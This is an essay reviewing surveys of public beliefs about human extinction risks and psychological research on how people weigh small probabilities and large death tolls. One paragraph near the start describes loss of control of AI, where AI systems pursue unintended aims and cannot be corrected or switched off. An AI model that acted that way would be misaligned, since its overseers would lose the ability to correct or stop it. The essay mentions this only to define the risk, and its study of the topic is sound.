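# Why publics react weakly to extinction risks, and what shifts them

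## Extinction risks and what surveys say the public believes

An extinction risk is the chance that an event kills every human being. Existential risk also includes events that leave survivors but permanently ruin humanity's prospects, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an irreversible loss of human control over the future. Pollsters mostly ask about extinction, which needs less explaining.

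In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh divides the possible causes into exogenous threats, such as an asteroid, and anthropogenic ones, such as war or a catastrophic physics accident. He notes that extinction by any of these routes would require events that have been very unlikely historically or have never happened, so nobody can estimate the odds from past cases.

Nuclear winter is the cooling and crop failure that would follow if a nuclear war set cities on fire and their soot blocked sunlight for years. The famine could kill people in countries that were not bombed. It is the main reason nuclear war counts as a possible extinction risk, though it is much less certain that the famine could kill everyone.

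An asteroid roughly ten kilometres across hit what is now Mexico 66 million years ago and caused a mass extinction. Collisions on that scale are very rare. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid causes human extinction at about one in a million, a figure cited in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, a post by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that prioritises extinction risks.

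An engineered pandemic would start with a pathogen that someone altered or built in a laboratory and then released, by accident or on purpose. Its designer could make it both highly lethal and easy to spread, a combination that is rare in nature. Most polls list the risk only as "a pandemic", so their results don't show whether respondents had a natural or an engineered disease in mind.

Loss of control of AI means that AI systems more capable than people pursue aims their makers did not intend, and nobody can correct them or switch them off. This could cause human extinction, or it could leave people alive but with no say over the future. Survey questions about extinction don't cover the second outcome.

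### Belief, worry, priority and action

People can react to a risk in four ways: they can believe it is likely, worry about it, give it priority over other issues, or act on it by voting, paying or campaigning. A reaction can be weak on one of these measures and strong on another, so the common complaint that the public reacts weakly to extinction risks is hard to assess without knowing which measure the critic means.

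Some people think a possible cause of extinction is likely to wipe out humanity but don't worry about it. In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens about nine possible causes. Nearly as many were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons (66%) as thought them at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity (70%). But while 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to do so, only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about it.

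The think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) pointed out that respondents may take "concerned" to refer to how probable an outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Its own poll of 2,444 US adults, also in April 2023, therefore asked separately how much people worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI and how likely they thought AI was to cause extinction. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, while 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years. Those who worried tended to expect AI to do more harm than good overall, and worry was more closely tied to this expectation than to belief in extinction. The poll had no matching question about worry over crime or money, so the 72% does not show that AI worried people less than other things did.

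Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters thought extinction from AI likely, but 6% put AI among their top two issues. Questionnaires measure action less well than beliefs or priorities, because respondents can only report what they have done or predict what they would do.

Polls often ask which disasters the government should have contingency plans for, a question that fits none of the four measures well. When YouGov asked British adults this in early 2022, 79% said nuclear war, though only 43% had picked it as one of the most likely causes of extinction. For the bees dying out, the figures were 72% and 16%. Respondents give up nothing by saying yes to a plan, not even another plan, so such majorities are poor evidence of priority.

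### Which causes people name

Pollsters mainly find out what people think might end humanity by asking an open question or offering a list of risks. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) used an open question, asking 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the sorting by hand. Climate change was the most common answer at 58%, followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%, pandemics at 37%, and cosmic events such as asteroids at 25%. About 9% mentioned AI.

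Rethink Priorities' US poll of April 2023 asked people to choose one extinction risk from a list. Nuclear war came first with 42%, climate change came second, a pandemic got 8% and AI 4%. More recent American figures come from two YouGov polls that offered a longer list and let people choose up to three items: *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which surveyed 1,128 adult citizens in August, and *The Rapture* (2025), which surveyed 1,101 in September.

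| Cause | Britain 2024, three answers in own words (Elsey and Moss) | Britain 2023, up to three from a list (YouGov, cited by Elsey and Moss) | US April 2023, one from a list (Rethink Priorities) | US August 2025, up to three from a list (YouGov) | US September 2025, same list (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% | 42% | 55% | 51% |
| Climate change | 58% | 38% | – | 34% | 35% |
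| Pandemic | 37% | 29% | 8% | 26% | 26% |
| Asteroid or other cosmic event | 25% | 20% | – | 22% | 25% |
| AI | 9% | 17% | 4% | 16% | 12% |

Much of the variation in the table comes from differences in how many causes each respondent chose. Polls that allow only one choice don't record people's second and third choices. That is probably why pandemics get 8% in one American poll and 26% in two others. It also means that many more people could consider AI a real threat than the 4% who chose it. Even when surveys set the same limit, respondents may give different numbers of answers. Nearly everyone in the British open survey filled all three spaces, whereas YouGov's British respondents ticked about two items each, so most causes should score higher in the open survey even if opinion is identical.

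Climate change leads in the open survey partly because of how the answers were categorized. Elsey and Moss counted "war" separately from nuclear weapons. When the two are combined, 75% of respondents named war or weapons of mass destruction, while 65% named climate change or another environmental problem.

AI fell from 17% to 9% in the open format, although arithmetically it should have risen, as climate change and pandemics did. Elsey and Moss suggest two reasons. People may not think of extinction by AI until they see it on a list, where it looks plausible. Or they may think of it but fear looking silly if they volunteer it, a fear that a printed option removes.

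There is a little evidence on the second idea. Rethink Priorities asked Americans to guess what share of the population thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, on the theory that people will attribute to others a view they hesitate to admit. The median guess was 13%, while 9% held the view themselves. Slight embarrassment could explain the gap, but so could people overestimating how alarmed others are. The views people state openly can also change. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share of Americans who put AI in their top three rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in the latest round. These were samples of 300, and the organisation calls its method rough because some participants plainly did not take the questions seriously.

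Nuclear war is the most consistent answer across groups. In the August 2025 poll, 56% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans chose it, while 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans chose climate change. Events can still change how many people choose nuclear war. YouGov found that the share of Britons naming it rose from 43% in January 2022 to 61% after Russia invaded Ukraine, while the share naming every other cause stayed about the same. AI's four-point dip between the two American polls of 2025 may not reflect a real shift. It is close to what sampling error alone can produce, and in the September questionnaire the question came after ten others about God, the Bible and the end of the world.

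### How likely people think extinction is

Researchers have to ask for a number to learn how probable people think extinction is, because people can name a possible cause without thinking it likely. In July 2018, 395 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, estimated the percentage chance that humans would die out within 50, 100 and 500 years.

| Time span | Median | Mean | Typed 0% | Typed 50% or more |
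|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1% | 8% | 34% | 6% |
| 100 years | 5% | 16% | 20% | 13% |
| 500 years | 20% | 29% | 7% | 30% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Half the survey used the words "go extinct" and half used "be wiped out", with no significant difference in the answers. Respondents' median confidence in their 50-year estimate was 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. Yet 49 of them wrote in the comments, without being asked, that they rarely or never thought about human extinction, and the medians look more like round numbers than worked-out beliefs. Taken literally, they imply about four times as much risk in the second half-century as in the first, and then a lower rate of risk per century for the next four hundred years.

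Still, the 5% figure has recurred. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a set of five studies with a total of 2,147 participants in the US and China, found the same American median for this century. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a third group, 912 college graduates, to compare them with the participants in a forecasting tournament. The graduates' median for extinction by 2100 was also 5%. Among the tournament participants, superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 1%, and specialists in the various hazards gave 6%.

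### What the answer format does to the number

The researchers then asked the graduates again, after showing them the odds of ten events, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) through death by lightning (1 in 300,000) to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time the graduates answered by filling in the blank in "1 in X". Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. The first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000, though the graduates had seen no new argument or evidence about extinction.

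The economist Ezra Karger, who worked on the tournament, discusses the result in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. His team suspected that people who state a low probability often do not distinguish 5% from one in a million. The example odds may have prompted participants to give tiny numbers, and a follow-up gave this some support. When the researchers removed the lowest odds from the list, several participants moved to whatever was now the lowest. Karger says these people may be badly calibrated, but they may also be using the bottom of any scale to say that the risk is very low. Percentage scales can produce the same behaviour with higher numbers, because people who type whole numbers have no option between 0 and 1%. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself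 an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at around 15%.

The experiment both changed the examples and replaced percentages with odds, so it cannot show which mattered more. Older surveys point to the same weakness. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg asked several groups on Mechanical Turk an identically worded question about extinction within 50 years, offering eighteen answers, six of them below 1%. One group's median was 1% and another's was 0.00001%, or one in ten million. Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who surveyed 2,073 people in four English-speaking countries in 2013, offered nothing lower than 1% and labelled that option "no chance, almost no chance". Of their respondents, 24% put the chance of extinction within a century at 50% or more, compared with 13% in the 2018 survey, where people typed their own figure.

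Specialists' estimates may be steadier than the public's. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey of AI researchers, three randomly assigned versions of a question about extreme risk from AI all produced medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. But those versions differed in wording, which made little difference to the public's answers in 2018 either. Karger said his team had not yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters, so nobody knows how far their estimates would fall.

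Asking for a date instead of a probability gives different results, though they conflict less than they seem to. In YouGov's 2022 British poll, only 15% expected extinction within 500 years. This is consistent with a median probability of 20% over the same period, since a person who sees a one-in-five chance should answer that extinction will probably not happen by then. It is fairer to compare the 15% with the 30% of Americans in the 2018 survey who put the chance at half or more. The date question still gives a lower figure, but by a factor of two rather than hundreds of thousands, and the two surveys used different countries and samples.

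Verbal scales have the opposite effect. In YouGov's April 2023 poll of Americans, 18% said the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, and 51% within a millennium. The order of questions also mattered. When asked about extinction in general, before any cause was mentioned, 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When then asked about specific causes, 66% were concerned about extinction from nuclear weapons and 46% about extinction from AI. YouGov treats this as a case of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific story more likely than the broader event that includes it.

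The spread is widest for AI. In that one month, American polls using different questions found that 4% of adults saw AI as the most likely cause of extinction, 9% thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely, with no date given. Answers also vary when surveys ask for a percentage. Elsey and Moss cite an earlier US survey by Rethink Priorities in which the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, but the most common answer was around 1%. The college graduates in the tournament study had said 2%.

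### A difficulty for the usual account of neglect

Survey results do not support the common explanation that people fail to act on extinction risks because they consider extinction too improbable. The public's median estimate of 5% for this century is close to specialists' estimates, and the public is much more alarmed than specialists about some hazards. In the 2023 YouGov poll, 37% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about extinction by asteroid, which Ord gives a one-in-a-million chance. Only a minority rule extinction out. In 2022, 23% of Britons said that humans would never die out, and 20% of the 2018 sample put the chance of extinction in the coming century at zero.

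Most people probably have no specific probability in mind, only a loose sense that extinction could happen but probably won't soon, which they translate into whatever scale the survey gives them. A 2018 finding fits this reading. The probability people typed barely predicted how high a priority they thought the government should give to preventing extinction, with correlations of only 0.18 to 0.19. If people really believe the odds are about 1 in 15 million, as answers in the odds format suggest, then the familiar explanation holds and they react weakly because they consider the risk negligible. But some participants readily chose the bottom of whichever list they saw, so it isn't safe to assume that this figure is the true belief and 5% is the error.

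The same respondents did want the government to do more. On a scale from 0 (no resources) to 10 (the number one priority), their median rating was 2.5 for how much the government does to prevent extinction and 6.2 for how much it should do. They might have said the same about schools or hospitals, but they were not asked. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* did compare extinction with other issues. Its American participants, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, said the chance would have to reach about 30% before prevention should be the top priority.

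## How people respond to small probabilities

For about half a century, psychologists and economists have studied how people deal with unlikely losses, and their findings conflict. In some experiments people pay several times too much to escape a small risk, and in others they ignore it. Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) reviewed this work in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* and could not tell from it whether people would be too cautious or too reckless about extinction. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2016) argues that people find it hard to keep in mind both that a catastrophe would be awful, which is a reason to take precautions, and that it is unlikely, which is a reason not to bother, so they focus on one and play down the other.

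### When someone states the odds

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the standard account of how people choose between gambles with stated odds. In this theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a "decision weight" instead of by its probability. The weight measures how much the outcome influences their choice, not how likely they think it is, so someone can know that a risk is 1% and still choose as if it were larger.

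Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated these weights from the choices of 25 graduate students, who repeatedly picked between a gamble and a sure amount of money. They fitted this formula to the answers:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here p is the stated probability and g is a number estimated from the choices. If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. If g is somewhat below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. The median g was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a 1% chance of a loss, p^g is 0.0417 and (1 − p)^g is 0.9931. Their sum is 1.0348, which raised to the power 1/0.69 is 1.051. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.051 gives about 0.04, so the 1% risk gets a weight of about 4%.

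The students' raw choices were less consistent. They treated a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to a sure loss of $14, which is 3.5 times the average loss of $4. But they treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equivalent to a sure loss of $3, which is 1.5 times the average loss of $2.

Tversky and Kahneman said their formula fits well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, so even the 1% example lies outside its range. For much smaller risks, the formula gives results that are hard to believe. At one in a million, Toby Ord's figure for extinction by asteroid, the weight is about 1 in 14,000, some seventy times the probability, and the ratio keeps growing as the risk shrinks. Because the formula always gives small risks too much weight, it cannot explain why people neglect them. Under the formula, the public's median estimate of 5% for extinction this century would get a weight of about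 11%, and people would demand more protection than the odds justify. Tversky and Kahneman also limited their prediction of caution about unlikely losses to outcomes that "are not extreme", which rules out extinction.

### When people learn the odds themselves

Most risks come without a stated probability. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested whether this affects people's choices. The researchers gave six pairs of gambles to 100 students in Haifa. Half the students read the outcomes and odds on a screen. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each gamble, and could press them as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before making one choice for real money.

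In one pair, students chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The sure loss was chosen by 64% of the students who read the odds, but only 28% of those who sampled. Across the six pairs, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if those who sampled gave the rare event too little weight.

The students who sampled pressed the buttons a median of only 15 times per pair, or about seven times for each button. An event with a 10% chance fails to appear in seven draws almost half the time, and 78% of these students saw the rare event less often than its true probability implied. In the pair with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen that loss less often than expected gambled, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected. Recent draws also influenced their choices more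 than early ones, and a rare event is seldom among the most recent draws.

Critics answered that the students may have accurately weighed the outcomes they saw but seen too few of them. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe this objection and argue that small samples don't fully explain the underweighting. The dispute hardly matters for extinction, because everyone's sample contains no cases.

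Later studies found a smaller difference in the same direction. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, cite a meta-analysis in which the average gap was about 19 points when people chose between a risky and a safe option, and 7 when both options were risky. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) calls underweighting of rare events one of the most robust findings about decisions from experience. But these studies use "rare" broadly. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues counted any event with a probability of 20% or less, and their rarest event had a probability of 2.5%.

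### Paying nothing or paying too much

Insurance experiments measure more directly how much protection people want. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss (the probability multiplied by the amount) except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents. The researchers then raised the loss to $40, and this split persisted through 50 rounds. The repeated rounds could teach people little, since at 1% there is about a 60% chance that no loss occurs in 50 rounds.

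*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports the same split between people who paid nothing for protection and people who paid something, in an experiment with large sums and very small probabilities. When the odds were vague, fewer people paid nothing and the rest paid more than when the odds were exact. If this result applies to extinction, people ought to be somewhat less dismissive of it because nobody knows the odds.

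When responses split into two such groups, the average describes almost nobody. The mean extinction estimates in the 2018 survey of Americans have a similar weakness, because many people typed zero and a few gave very high figures. But the survey answers were beliefs and the insurance bids were payments, so the people who typed zero may not be the ones who would refuse to pay.

The usual explanation for the zero bids is a threshold, a probability below which people treat a risk as nonexistent. Paul Slovic and colleagues raised the idea in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), after finding that people bought more insurance against likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. They offered another explanation too, that each extra dollar of loss bothers people less than the one before. Subsequent studies found the effect "somewhat reduced", according to Theil,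 in *To Insure or not to Insure?*

Ignoring very small risks can be sensible. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, point out that finding out the true odds of a rare loss may take more effort than the insurance is worth. The argument looks even stronger for extinction, because ordinary people can't find reliable odds however hard they try. But a government can be wrong to ignore a risk that each citizen sensibly ignores. If 200 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, an average of 400 will die, even though each person can reasonably disregard the risk.

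A threshold doesn't obviously explain neglect of extinction, because the public's median estimate of 5% is well above the 1% at which the insurance bids split. The time span may matter. A 5% risk over a century is about 1 in 2,000 a year, so the same risk could be above someone's threshold when they think about the century and below it when they think about next year. Research on driving provides weak evidence for this. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt, though people make tens of thousands of trips in a lifetime.

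### Probability neglect

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "probability neglect" for a different pattern, in which people react to how bad an outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he says this happens most when the outcome arouses strong emotion. His main evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock.

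| Outcome to avoid | Median payment at a 1% chance | Median payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

For the cash loss, payments roughly followed the probability. For the shock, a risk 99 times as large raised the payment by less than half. But the participants only imagined the shock and the payment.

Sunstein ran his own test, asking 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Raising the risk from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 increased the average payment by 173% when the cancer was described plainly and by 81% when the description was gruesome. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives little support to his claim about emotion. But payments rose far less than tenfold in both conditions, which shows how weakly people respond to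 the number itself. Sunstein also cites work by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, who found that people would pay about the same premium whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 10 million. He argues that people are insensitive to differences between low probabilities whether or not emotion is involved.

Advocates sometimes use probability neglect to explain overreaction, but it can also produce indifference. Sunstein thinks people sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe", and pay no attention to a hazard they consider safe even if its probability rises. On this view, most people could ignore an extinction risk for decades and then suddenly become alarmed, without any change in its probability.

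In the 2018 survey, people's estimates of the likelihood of extinction were only weakly linked to the priority they gave to preventing it. Probability neglect would produce this pattern, but so would random guessing. It is less clear that extinction arouses the strong emotion in Sunstein's account of probability neglect, since some respondents said they hardly ever thought about extinction.

### What a quiet record can teach

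People can learn little about the risk of rare disasters from experience. If the yearly risk of some catastrophe is 0.1%, the chance of going 50 years without it is 0.999^50, or about 95%. A person would have to live for almost 700 years to have an even chance of seeing it. Fifty years without the catastrophe are nearly as likely with this risk as with no risk at all, so they hardly help anyone tell whether the risk exists. They are better evidence against larger risks. If the yearly risk were 5%, the chance of going 50 years without the catastrophe would be about 8%.

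The 0.1% is only an illustration here, but it once circulated as an estimate of the risk of human extinction. Sandman traces it to the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed the figure for a modelling exercise. In 2016 a Global Priorities Project report presented it as an estimate, and *The Atlantic* told readers they were more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. The project and the magazine both later issued corrections.

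Hertwig and Wulff apply similar reasoning to Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944. Nearly 800,000 people live in its danger zone despite warnings from volcanologists and offers of money to move. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating whether a run will continue, puts the chance that tomorrow will be quiet at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n quiet days. For someone who has lived there for 20 quiet years, that is over 99.9%. But the same rule gives only an even chance that the next 20 years will all be quiet, so a resident who reasonably feels safe about tomorrow still has little evidence that she will be safe for the rest of her life.

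Extinction is a harder case, because nobody can have lived through it. Whatever the risk was in the past, anyone looking back will find that humanity survived. People can still learn from close calls, from the fossil record of other species' extinctions, and from nuclear wars, pandemics and smaller asteroid impacts that leave survivors.

Availability is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Sunstein notes that the number of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake and then falls as memories fade. Availability changes people's estimate of a probability, whereas probability neglect makes them stop caring what the probability is, though the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) follows the journalist Bryan Walsh in applying availability to extinction,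 arguing that people treat the threat of a large asteroid as unreal because no human has seen one on its way to Earth.

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the law professor Jonathan Wiener argues that societies learn to manage common problems, such as overfishing, through repeated experience, which they can't get with rare catastrophes. He calls the psychological effect of this lack of experience the "unavailability" heuristic, and he also points to people's numbness to mass death and the weakness of legal deterrents. He concludes that the inability to learn from experience is a better argument for acting in advance than uncertainty about the odds. He also expects experts to worry more than the public about these risks, the reverse of the usual pattern with vivid dangers such as plane crashes.

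The survey evidence for that last prediction is mixed. The public's percentage estimates are no lower than the specialists', and enough people name asteroids without prompting that the threat is evidently available to them in some sense. But if the graduates' far lower answers in the "1 in X" format are closer to what people believe, Wiener is right by a wide margin. Even if he is wrong about beliefs, he could be right about priorities, since people may picture an asteroid impact without feeling that it concerns them.

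### From laboratory losses to extinction

A small annual risk of extinction, like any other small risk, will produce mostly uneventful years. It is less certain that the psychological findings apply to extinction. The experiments on probability weighting, sampling and insurance involved only money, some of it hypothetical, and participants survived their losses. Applying the results to extinction assumes that people treat the end of humanity in the same way, and even if they do, the findings conflict.

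Hertwig and Wulff sort decisions by whether people have a description of the risk, personal experience of it, both or neither. Someone who reads that there is a 5% chance of extinction has a description but no experience of the event, and in laboratory studies people in that position give rare outcomes too much weight. Merely mentioning a rare outcome can raise the weight people give it, according to *Humans as intuitive classifiers*. But the same reader also has decades of experience of humanity not going extinct, and when warnings conflict with experience, people often go by their experience. Hertwig and Wulff give the example of South Koreans, who largely disregard North Korea's missile tests, of which there were 147 between 1984 and March 2020.

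In experiments, a warning has more influence if it comes before people start making decisions than after a run of safe outcomes. If that carries over, it should be easier to alarm people about a new technology than about nuclear weapons after eighty years without a nuclear war, but this is a guess. When people have no experience of a risk and there is no sound basis for estimating its probability, Hertwig and Wulff say that research on the gap is "mute". Loss of control of AI probably fits that description better than any other major extinction risk.

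Maier and colleagues tried to get around the problem by building extinction into a game. Their 157 participants each made 100 choices between two lotteries. The safe one paid 1p half the time and otherwise nothing. The risky one had a 47.5% chance of paying 10p, a 47.5% chance of paying nothing and a 5% chance of "extinction", after which a mushroom cloud appeared on the screen and the player could earn no more. Players kept their earlier winnings after extinction in one version of the game and lost them in the other.

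In the first version, a risky choice earns 4.25p more than a safe one on average, but carries a 5% chance of forfeiting all future winnings. The risk is therefore worth taking only when those future winnings are worth less than 85p (4.25p divided by 0.05). The best strategy is to play safe for 56 rounds and take the risk for the last 44, which gives a player about a 10% chance of surviving to the end. In the version where extinction also wipes out past winnings, the best strategy is to start with risks and grow more careful as the winnings increase, and 67% of players following it would survive.

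Players who kept their winnings were too cautious, since 23% of them survived, more than twice as many as the best strategy would produce. Among players who stood to lose everything, 57% survived, which was not significantly different from the best strategy's 67%. These players also made safer choices over time, which was the best way to play, though the researchers had not guessed this.

So people can give proper weight to the future they would lose to extinction, at least when the odds are on the screen, the number of rounds is fixed and the money is their own. This counts against the idea that they are incapable of reasoning about a small chance of losing everything to come. But the 5% risk applied to every risky choice, so a player who made 14 of them was more likely than not to be wiped out, which is very different from facing a 5% risk over a century. Players also risked only their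 own future and didn't have to persuade anyone else to choose the safe lottery.

The game also offered a completely safe option, which humanity does not have. Maier and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Amy Perfors and Nicholas Van Dam, in which a rare disaster wiped out players' winnings but let them keep playing. Players avoided the riskier of two lotteries when only that one included the disaster, even when it was the better bet. They preferred the riskier lottery when both included the disaster, even when it was the worse bet.

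## How people judge the size of a catastrophe

How much effort a risk deserves depends on both its likelihood and its severity, and the case for attending to extinction rests mostly on severity. A 1% chance of losing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so even a small chance looks important. But this argument only persuades people who respond to the difference between a large number and a much larger one, and in many experiments people hardly do.

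### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Scope neglect means valuing the prevention of a harm about the same however many people or things it affects. The best-known demonstration came out of the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. Exxon expected the government to claim damages for wildlife, which has no market price. Economists often value such things by asking people in a survey what they would pay to protect them, so Exxon funded a test of these surveys. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes a survey about migratory waterfowl that die after landing in ponds of waste oil. The 1,205 respondents, shoppers at two malls near Atlanta, stated the most their household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, for nets over the ponds. About a third read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, a third 20,000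 and a third 200,000.

The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. These figures exclude 29% of the shoppers, mostly people who gave no number or whose answer of zero the researchers treated as a protest. Most of the statistical tests found no difference between the groups. With samples at least twice as large, the small rise at 200,000 birds might have been statistically significant, but it would still have been about a tenth for a hundred times as many birds.

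Payments could not have risen in proportion to the number of birds, since few households could afford a hundred times $80, or $8,000 a year. The researchers tested only whether payments rose at all. William Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass this simple test.

A more serious objection is that each shopper saw only one number. Someone who sees only the figure of 20,000 birds can't easily tell whether it is large. The questionnaire did compare each number with the 8.5 million birds in the region, but this made all three look small: 2,000 was "much less than 1 percent" of the total, 20,000 was less than 1%, and 200,000 was about 2%. Kevin Boyle, another member of the team, raised this problem himself in a foreword to the 2010 edition. He pointed out that shoppers in a real market can see the alternatives, and that people respond more to the amount of damage when they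 choose between options that list different amounts. He added that such choices may overstate what people would really pay by even more than the older surveys do.

The dollar figures are unreliable. In a companion survey about oil spills, 34% of people asked if they would pay $1,000 a year said yes, but only 3% of those asked to name their own figure gave one that high. Many of the shoppers surveyed were probably expressing approval of a good cause rather than working out a price.

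*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, reports an experiment with 1,000 Americans on whether people take extinction more seriously after considering a smaller disaster. One group first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be before reducing it should be society's top priority. They then answered the same question about human extinction. Their median answer for extinction was 9.5%, against 20% in the group that had not considered the city. The comparison did make people take extinction more seriously, but it lowered the threshold only by a factor of about two, although extinction would kill some 8,000 times as many people as the loss of the city. It also did not change how they ranked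 extinction against other issues.

### Numbing to large death tolls

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked 162 students in Oregon whether a small country should send a water-purification plane to Rwandan refugee camps, where it could keep about 1,500 sick people alive each day. Some of the camps held 11,000 refugees and others 250,000. The students chose to send the plane 93% of the time when the camp was small and 59% of the time when it was large, although it would save the same number of lives in either. These figures exclude the 17% of students who wrongly believed that the plane would save many more people in a small camp. The plane would meet 45% of the need for clean water in a small camp but only 2% in a large one, and the students seem to have responded to that difference.

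The researchers call this psychophysical numbing, after the branch of psychology that measures how sensations grow with their causes. A light four times as intense may look only twice as bright. The usual formula is

perceived size = k × (actual size)^b

where k is a constant and b is a number estimated from people's judgments. If b is 1, perception keeps pace with reality. If b is below 1, each addition counts for less than the one before. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite a study of wars in which b was 0.32, so that a war with ten times as many deaths would seem only about twice as large. But b rose to 0.99 when people saw the same losses as deaths per day instead of deaths per war. Whatever causes the numbing, people can evidently judge the difference between death tolls when the numbers come in a form they can handle.

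Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found similar results in another experiment. They asked 165 students how many lives a new treatment would have to save to merit a $10 million grant, and 65% set a higher number if the disease killed more people. The same students then saw three treatments side by side, with the deaths from each disease before and after treatment. Only 16% ranked the treatments by the proportion of victims saved, and most ranked them by the number saved. The second task also drew attention to the lives saved rather than to how many people each disease killed, so the side-by-side layout may not fully explain the change.

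Later replications had mixed results. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports five new samples with 4,799 participants in total. The plane experiment replicated both times, though in one sample the effect was much weaker than in the original. In a smaller experiment from the original paper, 54 students had compared a programme to save 4,500 refugees with programmes for roads or jobs at home, and had favoured the refugee programme more when the camp was small. In all three replications of that experiment, participants favoured the refugee programme more when the camp was large. The scale of a disaster therefore influences how people value a rescue, but a larger scale doesn't always make them value it less.

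Psychologists also disagree about the cause of numbing. The researchers in Oregon attribute it to the way the mind registers any quantity. Christopher Olivola, writing for the British Academy, argues instead that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have heard of. Most deadly events kill few people, so people remember many small tolls and very few large ones. If he is right, numbing should vary between countries according to the disasters their people are used to. People would still rank extinction as the worst event imaginable, because it would exceed every toll they remember, but perhaps as only slightly worse than other very large catastrophes.

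### A risk that would kill everyone alive

People's concern stops growing once a death toll is large enough, but it does not disappear, so this scope neglect does not by itself explain why they neglect extinction. In nine experiments, Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012), in *The Risks We Dread*, found that people feared a risk that could kill 100 people more than one that could kill 10, but did not fear one that could kill 1,000 any more than one that could kill 100. If fear stays level from there on, people should fear extinction as much as a plane crash or a terrorist attack, and the public demands a great deal of protection against both of those. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero suggest that dread peaks at about 100 deaths because that is roughly the number of people anyone keeps in touch with. Extinction would kill everyone in that circle, so their explanation gives people no reason to be calm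 about it.

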